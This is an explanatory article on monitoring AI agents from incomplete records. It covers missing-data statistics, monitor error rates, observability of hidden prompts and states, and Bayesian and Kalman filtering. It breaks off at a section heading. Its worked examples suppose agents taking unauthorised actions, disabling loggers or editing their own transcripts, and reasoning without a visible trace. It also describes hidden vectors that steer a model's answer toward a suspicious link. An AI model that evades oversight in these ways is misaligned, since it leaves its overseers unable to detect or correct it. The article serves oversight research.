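# Forecasting and monitoring AI systems from partial records of their internal states and outputs

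## What monitoring records and where the gaps come from

Monitoring an AI system means recording what it does and searching the record for behaviour its overseers want to detect, count or forecast. The record is almost always partial. A company that runs an AI system a million times a month may store some runs in full, others in outline and others not at all, and its staff will read very few of them. The methods for working from partial records come from the statistics of missing data, which took its present form in the 1970s, and from recent research on reading language models' written reasoning and internal states.

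Most of the systems discussed here are language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as running a program or sending an email. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its instructions to its last output. A transcript is the stored record of a run.

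### The parts of a run

A company might ask an agent to repair a failing test in its accounting software. The run begins with instructions that describe the task and set standing rules about what the agent may touch. The network processes this text and computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for every token. These are lost when the computation ends unless someone has written code to save them. Before acting, the model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. It then issues a tool call, a piece of structured text that specifies an action for the surrounding software, such as opening a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model writes more reasoning. After many such rounds, the model produces its final output, a message that the test now passes.

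Suppose the agent opens a forbidden password file during a task. The tool call includes the file's name. The chain of thought may contain the reason for opening it, the activations may carry some trace of it, and the final message may well leave it out. How much an overseer can find out depends on which of these records the overseer has.

The developer that hosts the model can see the most, since its own machines compute the activations and generate the chain of thought. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026), a survey of five research projects, distinguishes reading activations, which requires access to the inside of the network, from using a separate monitor, which can work from the chain of thought and the tool calls. A monitor is a program or model that reads part of a run and scores it for some behaviour. Customers of the large commercial models mostly don't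 have the chain of thought, so they can't use a monitor that relies on it.

According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software passes back on later turns but cannot read. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its customers can get summaries on request but not the raw reasoning, though they do get a count of the hidden reasoning tokens. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download,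 do return the raw text, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can also save its activations.

When the customer's own software executes the tool calls, the customer sees some things the developer doesn't. The developer receives only the results that the software sends back, while any damage to the customer's files shows up in the customer's logs.

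An outside auditor can buy access to a system, start its own runs, and see what any customer would see of them. For other people's runs, it sees only what the developer or the customer agrees to share. Activations are probably the least likely record to be shared, because in most cases nobody stored them.

### What the record is for

An overseer may want to know whether a particular run contained the behaviour it is looking for (the target behaviour), or how often that behaviour occurs across all runs. It may also want to forecast whether a run in progress will go wrong, or how many cases to expect once the system has ten times as many users. These questions call for different records. A random sample of one run in a hundred gives a fair estimate of frequency but doesn't show what happened in any run outside the sample. The full transcript of one suspicious run may be enough to establish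 what happened in that run, but it is useless for estimating a rate. A forecast requires both good records and some reason to believe that future runs will resemble past ones.

Monitoring logs often serve different people, and a log that suits one group can easily lack what another needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three groups. Real-time overseers watch single outputs and can stop them. "Systemic" overseers follow aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers enforce law and contract.

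In a hypothetical deployment, a company runs an agent 1,000,000 times a month. In 1,000 of those runs, or 0.1%, the agent takes one unauthorised action, such as opening the password file. The overseer is trying to find out how many such runs there are. Of the million runs, 200,000 are long, and 600 of these include an unauthorised action. The other 400 unauthorised actions occur in the 800,000 short runs.

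### Why records have gaps

Some gaps are deliberate. An overseer with enough staff to review only 10,000 transcripts selects that many by some rule and leaves the rest unread. This is the least harmful kind of gap, because the overseer chose the rule and so knows each transcript's chance of being selected.

Storage costs cause other gaps, especially in records of activations. A hypothetical network of plausible size might compute 8,192 numbers at each of 80 layers for every token. At two bytes per number, recording them all would take 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 65 gigabytes for a run of 50,000 tokens. The text of that run would take perhaps 200 kilobytes.

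Privacy and restricted access also cause gaps. OpenAI has a stateless mode for organisations enrolled in "zero data retention", in which the customer's software has to carry the encrypted reasoning from turn to turn. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for returning summaries instead of raw reasoning.

Technical loss covers crashes, full disks, timeouts and bugs. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff confirmed that o3 and o3-pro sometimes left out the reasoning summary, particularly when the request included tools. This was an awkward gap for monitoring agents, which are models with tools. Both models are now old, and the same reply announced an improved pipeline for GPT-5.

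An agent that can write to its own log, or a person with the same access, can replace a true entry with a false one. This leaves no gap in the record, so coverage (the share of a stated set of runs or events that the record contains) does not change.

Even an honest entry can be missing, noisy or censored. A missing value is absent from the record. A noisy value is recorded but inexact, like a monitor's score or a summary that keeps the main ideas of the reasoning but omits a crucial sentence. A censored value is partly known because the overseer knows that it lies beyond some limit. For example, if logging stops after 50,000 tokens while the agent continues, and the log contains no unauthorised action, the overseer knows only that the first such action, if there was one, came later, so it would be a mistake to record the whole run as clean.

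A record can also end early because the run itself stopped. OpenAI's interface marks a response "incomplete" when it hits a token limit, which can happen before any visible output appears. If the agent had taken no unauthorised action by then, the run belongs in last month's count as clean. But it is censored evidence of what the agent does when it has room to finish, so it can mislead forecasters.

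Logging software can also lose information. When Claude skips reasoning, as it sometimes does on a simple request, the response has no reasoning block, whereas hidden reasoning leaves a block with an empty field. If the software stores both as a blank, the overseer can't tell from the log whether Claude skipped reasoning or its reasoning was hidden. Software that logs a run only when it finishes will omit crashed runs, so the overseer will calculate coverage against too small a total.

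### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

The harm a gap does depends on why it arose. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data, and the standard classification of gaps goes back to that paper. To state the classification for transcripts, let L be the length of a run, B be 1 if the run contained the target behaviour and 0 if not, and K be 1 if the transcript survives and 0 if not. The overseer has L for every run from billing records but can learn B only from the transcript.

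Transcripts are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap is unrelated to any data, seen or unseen:

P(K = 1 | L, B) = P(K = 1)

Transcripts can go missing when a storage server crashes and destroys whatever happened to be on it. The medical paper *Recoverability of causal effects under presence of missing data* gives a similar example, an accidental technical error in an electronic patient record.

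They are *missing at random*, an unhelpful name, when the chance of a gap may depend on what was recorded but, given that, not on what was not:

P(K = 1 | L, B) = P(K = 1 | L)

Some gaps depend on information that was recorded. For example, the program that uploads transcripts times out on long runs, but the length of every run is recorded. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives a classroom example in which students with low scores on a first calculus test are more likely to drop out before the second. The first score is recorded, and among students with the same score, dropping out is random.

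Records are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap depends on B even among runs of the same length. For example, the unauthorised action might switch off the logger, or the agent might delete its transcript afterwards.

In the invented deployment the three cases come out as follows, on average.

| What happens | Transcripts kept | Of these, with an unauthorised action | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
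| A crash destroys 10% of all transcripts | 900,000 | 900 | 0.100% |
| Uploads fail for half of the long runs | 900,000 | 700 | 0.078% |
| Half of the unauthorised actions disable the logger | 999,500 | 500 | 0.050% |

The crash only reduces precision. The failed uploads lower the measured rate, but the overseer can correct it. The review *Missing data in ecology* explains that when data are missing at random, the lost and surviving values have the same distribution among cases with the same recorded values. The surviving long transcripts show 300 cases in 100,000, or 0.3%. Applying that rate to all 200,000 long runs gives 600 cases, and adding the 400 from the short runs gives the true total of 1,000. The disabled logger is the worst of the three cases, even though it has by far the best coverage, at 99.95%. Correcting for length won't help there, because both long and short runs are lost.

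Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and that later authors used "missing at random" for two different conditions. The "realised" condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while the "everywhere" condition covers every pattern that could have occurred. For an overseer who applies the same procedure every month, the everywhere condition is the relevant one, because it supports claims about how an estimate behaves over repeated samples.

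### Why the record alone cannot settle which kind it is

In the failed-upload example, the overseer has 100,000 transcripts of long runs, 300 of which contain an unauthorised action, and knows that another 100,000 were lost. If timeouts were equally likely whether or not a run contained an unauthorised action, the lost transcripts held about 300 more cases. But they might have held 2,700. In that case, the long runs contained 3,000 cases, of which nine in ten were lost, compared with about half of the clean long runs, and the monthly total was 3,400. The surviving transcripts would be identical in both situations.

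Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this is no accident of the example. Any model of the complete data and its gaps splits into two factors:

f(observed values, pattern of gaps) × f(missing values | observed values, pattern of gaps)

Only the first factor affects how well a model fits the recorded data. An analyst can fit a model in which data are missing not at random, keep its first factor, and replace the second with the one that missing at random requires. The new model fits the recorded data exactly as well as the old one but makes different predictions about the missing data.

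The recorded data can, however, test some stronger assumptions. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) examines models that assume more than missing at random alone. With two yes-or-no variables that may both be missing, an unrestricted description of the recorded data takes eight free numbers. One such model, in which the first variable goes missing purely by chance and the second for reasons visible in the record, takes seven, so the data can rule it out. Data that fit the model would still not rule out its rivals. An analyst can also separate the two kinds of missingness by assuming a particular mathematical form for the data, but *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) notes that the data then cannot establish whether that form holds.

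Justifying the assumption that transcripts are missing at random requires knowledge of how the logging works. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition in terms of causes, which engineers can debate. With the recorded variables held fixed, the behaviour must not cause the loss of its own transcript, and the two must not share an unrecorded cause, such as a software fault that both leads the agent into unauthorised actions and crashes the logger. An upload that times out purely because of length may meet this condition, but the condition is not a safe assumption when the agent has permission to edit its logs.

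Mathur and colleagues show that correcting for every recorded field, which some methodologists recommend as a precaution, can introduce bias where there was none. For example, users might file complaints both after server outages, which also destroy transcripts, and after giving the agent muddled instructions, which also lead to unauthorised actions. Outages and muddled instructions are unrelated. Among runs with a complaint, though, those without an outage are more likely to have had muddled instructions, so the surviving transcripts in that group contain too many unauthorised actions. Correcting for complaints introduces this distortion. Mathur and colleagues advise using fully recorded variables that causally affect the behaviour or the loss of records, and leaving out those that are merely associated with them.

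### The error rates of a monitor

A monitor makes mistakes even on a perfect transcript. Its sensitivity is the share of runs with the target behaviour that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of runs without the behaviour that it flags. The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the behaviour, which is 0.1% in the invented deployment.

A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% that read all one million runs would flag 900 of the 1,000 runs with an unauthorised action and 9,990 of the 999,000 without one. Only about 8% of its 10,890 flags would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct.

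Sensitivity and the false positive rate alone are not enough to work out what share of a monitor's flags are wrong, because neither includes the base rate. Sisodia reports that researchers at OpenAI score chain-of-thought monitors by multiplying the sensitivity by the share of clean runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The invented monitor would get 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89 out of 1, an excellent score even though eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong. The measure works for comparing models, as the researchers intended, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms reviewers will have to read.

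Some monitors give a probability instead of a flag. A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the runs it puts at 30% should contain the behaviour. Training can improve calibration. In MIT work summarised by Sisodia, Damani and colleagues rewarded a language model for correct answers and subtracted the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

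A well-calibrated monitor is not necessarily useful. In the hypothetical deployment, a monitor that assigned every run a 0.1% probability of containing an unauthorised action would be perfectly calibrated but would find none of them. Calibration on a test set also may not carry over to real use. If half the runs in a test set contained an unauthorised action, 99% of the hypothetical monitor's flags would be correct, so the calibrated probability for a flag would be 99%, compared with 8% in the deployment, where such actions are much rarer.

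## Recovering a hidden state from incomplete and noisy observations

An overseer often reads a run's outputs to learn about something they don't show directly, such as a hidden instruction, the activations, or whether the agent has begun working towards an unauthorised action. Engineers have the same problem with physical machines. For example, a furnace operator may need to know the temperature in the middle of the furnace but have only one thermometer, on the wall. In control theory, a branch of engineering, a system's *state* is the set of quantities that, together with any later inputs, determines what the system does next. Control theorists have a test for whether measurements can determine the state, and methods for estimating it when they can't.

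### When outputs determine the state

A system is observable if its outputs over time determine its starting state. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (Ross, Drygala and colleagues, 2025) defines two starting states as indistinguishable if they give the same output at every measurement time, and a system as observable if no two different states are indistinguishable.

The test is simple for a linear system, in which the next state and the output are both weighted sums of the numbers in the current state:

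x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is a list of n numbers, A holds the weights that carry the state forward one step, and C holds the weights that produce the output y. The first three outputs are Cx(0), CAx(0) and CA²x(0), and later outputs follow the same pattern. Stacking C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. The outputs then give n independent equations for the n unknown starting values.

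Suppose an agent copies files at a steady rate. The state has two numbers, the total copied so far and the number copied per step. At each step the total grows by the rate, and the rate stays the same.

If the log records the total, then C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. For example, consecutive log entries of 40 and 47 give a starting total of 40 and a rate of 7 per step.

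If the log records only the rate, then C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 1). The rows are identical, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. A log of 7, 7, 7 is consistent with a starting total of 0 or of 40,000, and a thousand more entries would not show which is correct.

Ross and colleagues also give an equivalent test that shows what the log is missing. An eigenvector of A is a state that A only stretches or shrinks, without changing its proportions. The system is observable if every eigenvector produces a nonzero output. The file-copying system has one eigenvector, (1, 0), which represents some files copied and none being copied. A log of the rate shows zero for that state, no matter how many files have been copied.

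Real measurement schemes can fail in the same way. Ross and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how heat and waves spread, giving them only the average value in each square patch of the picture. They proved that the system is not observable when the material is uniform, because some patterns average to zero in every patch. The networks' errors fell sharply when the material varied from place to place.

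Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate when measurements are noisy. If each logged total has an error with variance σ², a rate calculated from neighbouring entries has an error variance of 2σ². Using entries ten steps apart reduces this to 2σ²/100. Control theorists use the observability Gramian to measure such differences. This matrix adds up how strongly each part of the state affects the outputs. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies these tools to Mamba, a language model with a compact internal state updated at each step. Most language models are transformers, which work differently and need a separate argument.

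### Language models with a fully visible context

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) made that argument in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. They half-jokingly define a "feeling" as an internal trajectory that an outsider can't infer from the output. They treat a transformer as a system whose state is its context window, the last c tokens it can take into account. At each step the model produces one token, which enters the window and pushes out the oldest.

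An observer who starts with no knowledge of the window therefore knows its latest t tokens after t steps, and the whole window after c steps. Control theorists call such a system reconstructible, because its outputs determine its current state even if they never determine its initial state. If the observer can also read the original prompt, they know the initial state too, and the model is observable.

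The prompt matters more in practice than one might expect from the theorem. An agent with a window of several hundred thousand tokens will usually finish before its own output has filled the window, so an observer without the prompt will usually never know the window's full contents. Random sampling of tokens is less of a problem because the log contains the tokens the model drew.

The tokens in the window also determine the activations, which the network computes from them by a fixed procedure. Repeating this computation requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network. A customer who has every token of a run but not the weights therefore can't compute the activations. A developer with the weights could store just the 200 kilobytes of text from the hypothetical 50,000-token run and recompute the 65 gigabytes of activations when needed.

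The recomputed values will be close but usually not identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking that a provider ran a model as promised, which requires the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed to match. Even then, the values can still differ, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and the server load. *DiFR* cites a test by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a Qwen3 model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, although the model always took its most likely token.

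Feeding the stored transcript back through the network avoids much of this trouble, because the tokens are fixed and a rounding difference cannot change the ones that follow. It is also fast, often running at three to five times the speed of generating the text, because the network can process the finished text in parallel. When Karvonen and colleagues checked a provider's tokens this way, using a shared seed, more than 98% matched the tokens that their own copy of the model would have chosen.

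Recomputation cannot show that the transcript is genuine. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider could write any text, run the model over it, and hand over activations that match perfectly.

A text can determine a model's activations without describing them. The fine-tuned transformers in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) carried out multi-step computations without outputting any of the steps. A reader of the text would see only the answer, even though anyone with the tokens and the weights could recompute the activations in which the computation took place.

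### Hidden prompts and continuous feedback

The guarantee depends on the observer seeing the whole window. Providers commonly place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text, and many keep it secret. Liu and colleagues modelled this by adding one hidden position to the window and testing whether its contents could still be recovered from the visible output.

The experiments used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with 20 to 100 user prompts from a collection of film-review sentences, always taking the most likely next token. For each user prompt, the hidden part was varied and up to 100 tokens of output were recorded, to find the largest group of hidden trajectories that produced the same text. The shares below are approximate.

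| What the observer did not know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hidden token | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed hidden vector that matched no token | 70% | 15% |
| How much of the previous step's output went back into the hidden position | 80% | 30% |

In a further version, the hidden position held a running average of all earlier steps. This was not observable either.

These figures are now of historical interest, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023. A single hidden token also influences the output much less than a page of instructions does, so it is unsurprising that many hidden tokens left the output unchanged. For both reasons, the table does not estimate the share of system prompts that a user of a current model would fail to tell apart. The logical point still holds, and it also applies to hidden reasoning, because a customer who receives only a summary of the chain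 of thought, or an empty field, is missing tokens that were in the model's window.

A hidden prompt can also have no visible effect at first. Liu and colleagues searched for hidden vectors that left the first part of an answer unchanged but altered what followed. In one example, LLaMA-2 opened with the same explanation of language models with and without the altered vector, but with it, the answer ended with a link to a suspicious website. The search took less than ten minutes on graphics cards that were already old. An overseer who had seen only the opening could not have told the two versions apart.

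Choosing the right question makes a hidden state a good deal easier to recover. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt so that different hidden tokens would lead GPT-2 to different answers. This reduced the largest group of indistinguishable tokens to 1% of the 1,000 tested, or about ten. An auditor who can run the model can use this method, but an overseer working from existing logs is limited to the questions users happened to ask.

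The guarantee also fails if the model feeds continuous values, rather than tokens, back into itself, as do the experimental models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), which reason in hidden states instead of words. Liu and colleagues proved this by constructing a model whose internal state keeps moving within a bounded region while its output never changes. Other models with continuous feedback may still be observable, but an overseer can no longer assume that they are.

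### Where the information is lost

Most later research has studied the reverse problem of recovering a model's input from its internals or outputs. This work gives a fairly precise idea of where information about a hidden prompt disappears.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token, so the network preserves the information in the prompt. "Almost never" means that random starting weights have zero probability of causing such a collision, and ordinary training does not move them to values that would. Liu and colleagues had assumed that many different texts share the same internal state, but this result makes that very unlikely for prompts that fit in the context window.

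The proof requires smooth mathematical operations and exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to a few bits, which companies often do to save memory. Anyone can also create a collision on purpose by giving two tokens identical internal codes. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models.

The SipIt algorithm recovers the input text one token at a time. Given the activations at every position, it tries candidates for the first token until one produces the matching values, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. An overseer that deletes transcripts for privacy but keeps all the activations can therefore still recover the text. Recovery is harder when less of the activation record is available, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, treats computation as the main obstacle,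 since it is already known that only one text fits the record.

A language model uses its last activations to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this step also keeps the information about the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues to these probabilities. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a network to guess hidden prompts from the probabilities at successive steps. On prompts of the same kind as its training data, the network recovered 51% word for word for Llama 2 Chat and 33% for the newer Llama 3 Instruct. On a set of ordinary conversations, it recovered 13% and 5%. Using probabilities from more steps helped, probably because some parts of a prompt don't affect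 the answer until later.

Most of the information loss occurs when the model picks a single token and discards the other probabilities. Many prompts can lead to the same text. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for any prompt that would have produced a similar response. They train a second model on reversed text from the target model, so that it learns to predict each token from those that follow. Given a response, this second model generates possible prompts, which they test by submitting them to the target. An overseer who used the method on an unexplained output would get a list of instructions that could have caused it, but the true one might not be on the list.

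### Updating a probability with each observation

When the outputs are consistent with several hidden states, the overseer can assign each state a probability and revise it as observations arrive. This is called Bayesian filtering. It requires a starting probability for each state (the prior), the probability of each observation in each state, and a model of how the state changes over time.

Take a risky group of runs within the invented deployment. At any moment, 1% of these runs are in a bad state, meaning that the agent has begun working towards an unauthorised action, and the rest are in a good state. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% reads each step. After one alert, Bayes' rule gives

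P(bad | alert) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0080 / 0.0575 ≈ 14%

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds of a bad state are 1 to 99. An alert is 0.8/0.05 = 16 times more likely in the bad state than in the good one, so the odds after an alert are 16 to 99, which is again a probability of 14%. The factor of 16 is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence regardless of the prior.

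A second alert would multiply the odds by 16 again and raise the probability to 72%, but only if the monitor's mistakes at the two steps were independent. If the agent quotes a harmless security manual and the monitor misreads the quotation at both steps, the second alert adds no information, and the probability should stay at 14%. Monitors that reread a growing transcript probably make many errors of this kind, so an overseer who multiplies the odds by 16 for every alert will become far too confident.

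Between observations the state itself may change. Suppose that at each step a run in the good state has a 0.1% chance of turning bad and that bad runs stay bad. With no observations at all, ten steps would take the probability from 1% to about 2%. The general filter combines both stages. For state j at time t,

b(j, t) ∝ P(observation | j) × Σ P(i → j) × b(i, t−1)

where b is the overseer's probability for a state, the sum runs over every possible previous state i, and ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one.

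### A gap treated as evidence

A missing entry is also an observation if its chance depends on the state. In the invented example, suppose a log entry goes missing in 20% of steps in the bad state, perhaps because the agent sometimes interferes with the logger, and in 5% of steps in the good state. The probability after one missing entry is

P(bad | missing) = (0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0020 / 0.0515 ≈ 4%

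An overseer who ignored the gap would leave the probability at 1%. Two independent gaps each multiply the odds by 4, so together they multiply the odds by 16, as much as one alert does. But if a server crash destroyed five entries in a row, the five gaps are a single event, and treating them as independent would wrongly raise the probability to 91%.

A blank in the record can also be evidence that a step was good. Suppose the monitor sends a message only when it raises an alert, and no messages get lost. A blank then means that the monitor checked the step and raised no alert, which happens for 20% of bad steps and 95% of good ones.

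| What the overseer receives | Chance in the bad state | Chance in the good state | Probability of a bad state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| No message, from a monitor that reports only alerts | 20% | 95% | 0.2% |
| No log entry, where every step should have one | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| A log entry, not yet read | 80% | 95% | 0.8% |

The two silent cases look the same on the overseer's screen, but the bad state is about eighteen times as probable in one as in the other. If the monitor reports only alerts and the network also loses 20% of these messages in the bad state and 5% in the good one, silence is less reassuring, and the probability of the bad state is about 0.4%.

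Engineers who design battery-powered sensors use this effect deliberately. To save power, a sensor may transmit only when its reading crosses some limit. *Event-triggered Observability* (2022) notes that a receiver that knows this rule can still infer something about the reading when nothing arrives. *Improved event-based particle filtering in resource-constrained remote state estimation* (2022) replaces the missing reading with the set of all readings that would not have triggered a transmission, then calculates how likely a reading in that set would be for each possible state. This is the right way to treat a censored value. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) calls such silence "negative information" and ignores it to keep the estimator simple, which is reasonable for a sensor that has no motive to stay silent.

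The overseer can ignore a gap in the record without introducing bias only if the readings are missing at random and the chance of a gap is unrelated to the hidden state, given everything that was recorded. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) derives these fairly strict conditions for wearable activity trackers, which people take off at certain times of day.

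To interpret a gap, the overseer needs to know how likely one is when the agent is misbehaving and when it isn't (20% and 5% in the example), and can't learn this from the surviving log alone. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) reports that the hidden process can still be recovered well when gaps depend on the state, provided the chance of a gap in each state is known. An overseer could estimate these chances by running agents in a test environment, instructing some of them to take unauthorised actions, and counting lost entries in both groups. The estimate for the misbehaving group is less reliable, because an agent told to misbehave may leave the logger alone where an agent misbehaving for its own reasons would not. If the true figure for that group were 50% instead of 20%, one gap would imply a 9% chance that the agent is misbehaving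 instead of 4%.

### How uncertainty grows between observations

Some hidden quantities are amounts, not categories. Suppose an agent maintains a sales forecast in which every new figure builds on the last, so that an error of 10 at one step becomes 12 at the next. The overseer wants to track the error, x, using occasional checks against the true figures:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

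The growth factor a is 1.2 here, w is new random error with variance q, and v is the inaccuracy of the check, with variance r. The standard method for such a system is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It stores an estimate of x and the variance P of that estimate, a measure of how far off it is likely to be. At every step it first predicts:

variance after prediction: M = a²P + q

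If a check arrives, the filter moves its estimate a fraction M/(M + r) of the way towards the new reading, and the variance falls to Mr/(M + r). If no check arrives, the estimate stays at the prediction and the variance stays at M. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) derives the second case by treating a missing check as a reading whose error variance goes to infinity. The fraction then goes to zero, so the reading has no effect on the estimate.

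The table starts from a variance of 1, with q = 1, and shows the variance after a number of missed checks.

| Missed checks in a row | a = 0.8 | a = 1.0 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 123.2 |

When errors shrink on their own (a = 0.8), the variance levels off at about 2.8, and the overseer could wait indefinitely. When errors grow by a fifth at each step (a = 1.2), ten missed checks raise the variance more than a hundredfold. A single check with r = 1 would bring the variance back below 1, so the harm comes from decisions the overseer makes during the gap.

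Sinopoli and colleagues asked how many checks can go missing before the filter fails. They assumed that each one arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. The answer for a single quantity follows from the table's pattern. The chance that the last k checks were all lost is (1 − λ)ᵏ, and over k losses the variance grows roughly like a²ᵏ. The average variance therefore contains terms of the size [(1 − λ)a²]ᵏ, and these add up to a finite number only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1. Rearranged, this gives

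λ > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.2, checks must arrive with a probability above 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31%. For a quantity that doubles at every step, the probability must be above 75%. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a growth factor of 1.25, for which the threshold is 36%, and found that the error fell about a thousandfold when the arrival probability rose from just below the threshold to just above it.

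With several hidden quantities, applying the same formula to the fastest-growing one gives a minimum that is not always enough. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, worked out the exact threshold and found that evenly spaced observations can be part of the reason the minimum falls short. A quantity that swings between high and low on alternate steps looks constant to someone who sees every second step. Shifting the sampling times slightly at random makes the formula correct again.

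The threshold applies to the average variance, which rare, long runs of losses can dominate. With a = 1.2 and λ = 30%, just below the threshold, this average grows without bound, even though only 2.8% of steps follow ten or more losses in a row. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) therefore studies the probability that the variance stays below a chosen limit. This is probably more useful than the average to an overseer who can tolerate an occasional bad estimate.

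Losses that come in bursts are worse than the same number spread out. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) extended the analysis to a network that alternates between working and failing spells. Suppose a gap, once begun, continues at each step with probability 0.8. The relevant product is then 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.15, which is above 1, so the average variance grows without bound. This happens even if gaps begin after only one in 45 received entries, which leaves the log 90% complete. With independent losses, a log 31% complete would be enough to keep the average variance bounded.

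### Which assumptions fail for language-model agents

The Kalman filter assumes a linear system with known growth and noise, but a language model is nonlinear and has no single growth factor. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes text generation as a nonlinear system in which the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, can amplify small disturbances. The 80 different outputs from one input are a mild example, since the only disturbance was rounding. At some points in a run a small difference fades, and at others it determines whether the agent opens a file. An overseer who fitted one value of the growth factor a to the whole run would understate the uncertainty at the points where small differences change what the agent does.

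The rank test has the same weakness. Control theorists have a version for nonlinear systems, but Liu and colleagues note that it requires smoothness, which a system moving from token to token does not have. If a system has a finite number of states, one can instead search through the possible states to see which ones give the same output. Liu and colleagues could do this with 100 hidden tokens, but there are too many possible pages of hidden instructions to search them all.

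The Kalman filter also assumes that noise follows a bell curve, but the errors of a yes-or-no monitor can't follow one. This problem is easier to fix. The two-state filter above handles yes-or-no alerts directly, and a particle filter can handle more complicated cases by simulating many possible states and giving more weight to those that fit each new observation. Using either filter still requires knowing how often an agent moves from one state to another, which may change with every new version of the model.

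The most dangerous assumption to carry over is that losses are independent of the state. Sinopoli and colleagues saw this problem in their own application, a game in which a network of sensors tracks fleeing vehicles. Observations are more likely to fail when a vehicle nears the edge of the network, so the losses depend on where the vehicle is. An agent that can edit its own logs can create the same kind of dependence deliberately. The 31% threshold then doesn't apply, because the entries that arrive come mostly from when the agent behaved well, and the filter will give a wrong estimate with a small variance.

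It is also unclear how to define an agent's state. "Working towards an unauthorised action" is a category the overseer invented, whereas a vehicle has a position whether or not anyone tracks it. An agent might fit the category only partly, or move in and out of it over several steps.

Exact tracking of a hidden state in language-model text is possible when an experimenter creates the state. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable steered a language model by adjusting its activations as it wrote. The variable had eight possible values and switched between them with known probabilities. An observer who knew those probabilities, and the model's token probabilities under each value, could apply the Bayesian filter at each token to calculate the exact probability of each value. The experiment also had to clear the model's cache, which stores the results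 of earlier computation, after each token. Otherwise the cache would have kept traces of earlier values, and the next token would have depended on the variable's whole history instead of only its current value. These conditions don't hold for agents in ordinary use, because they keep their caches and no one has a list of their hidden states.

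## Choosing which signals to record

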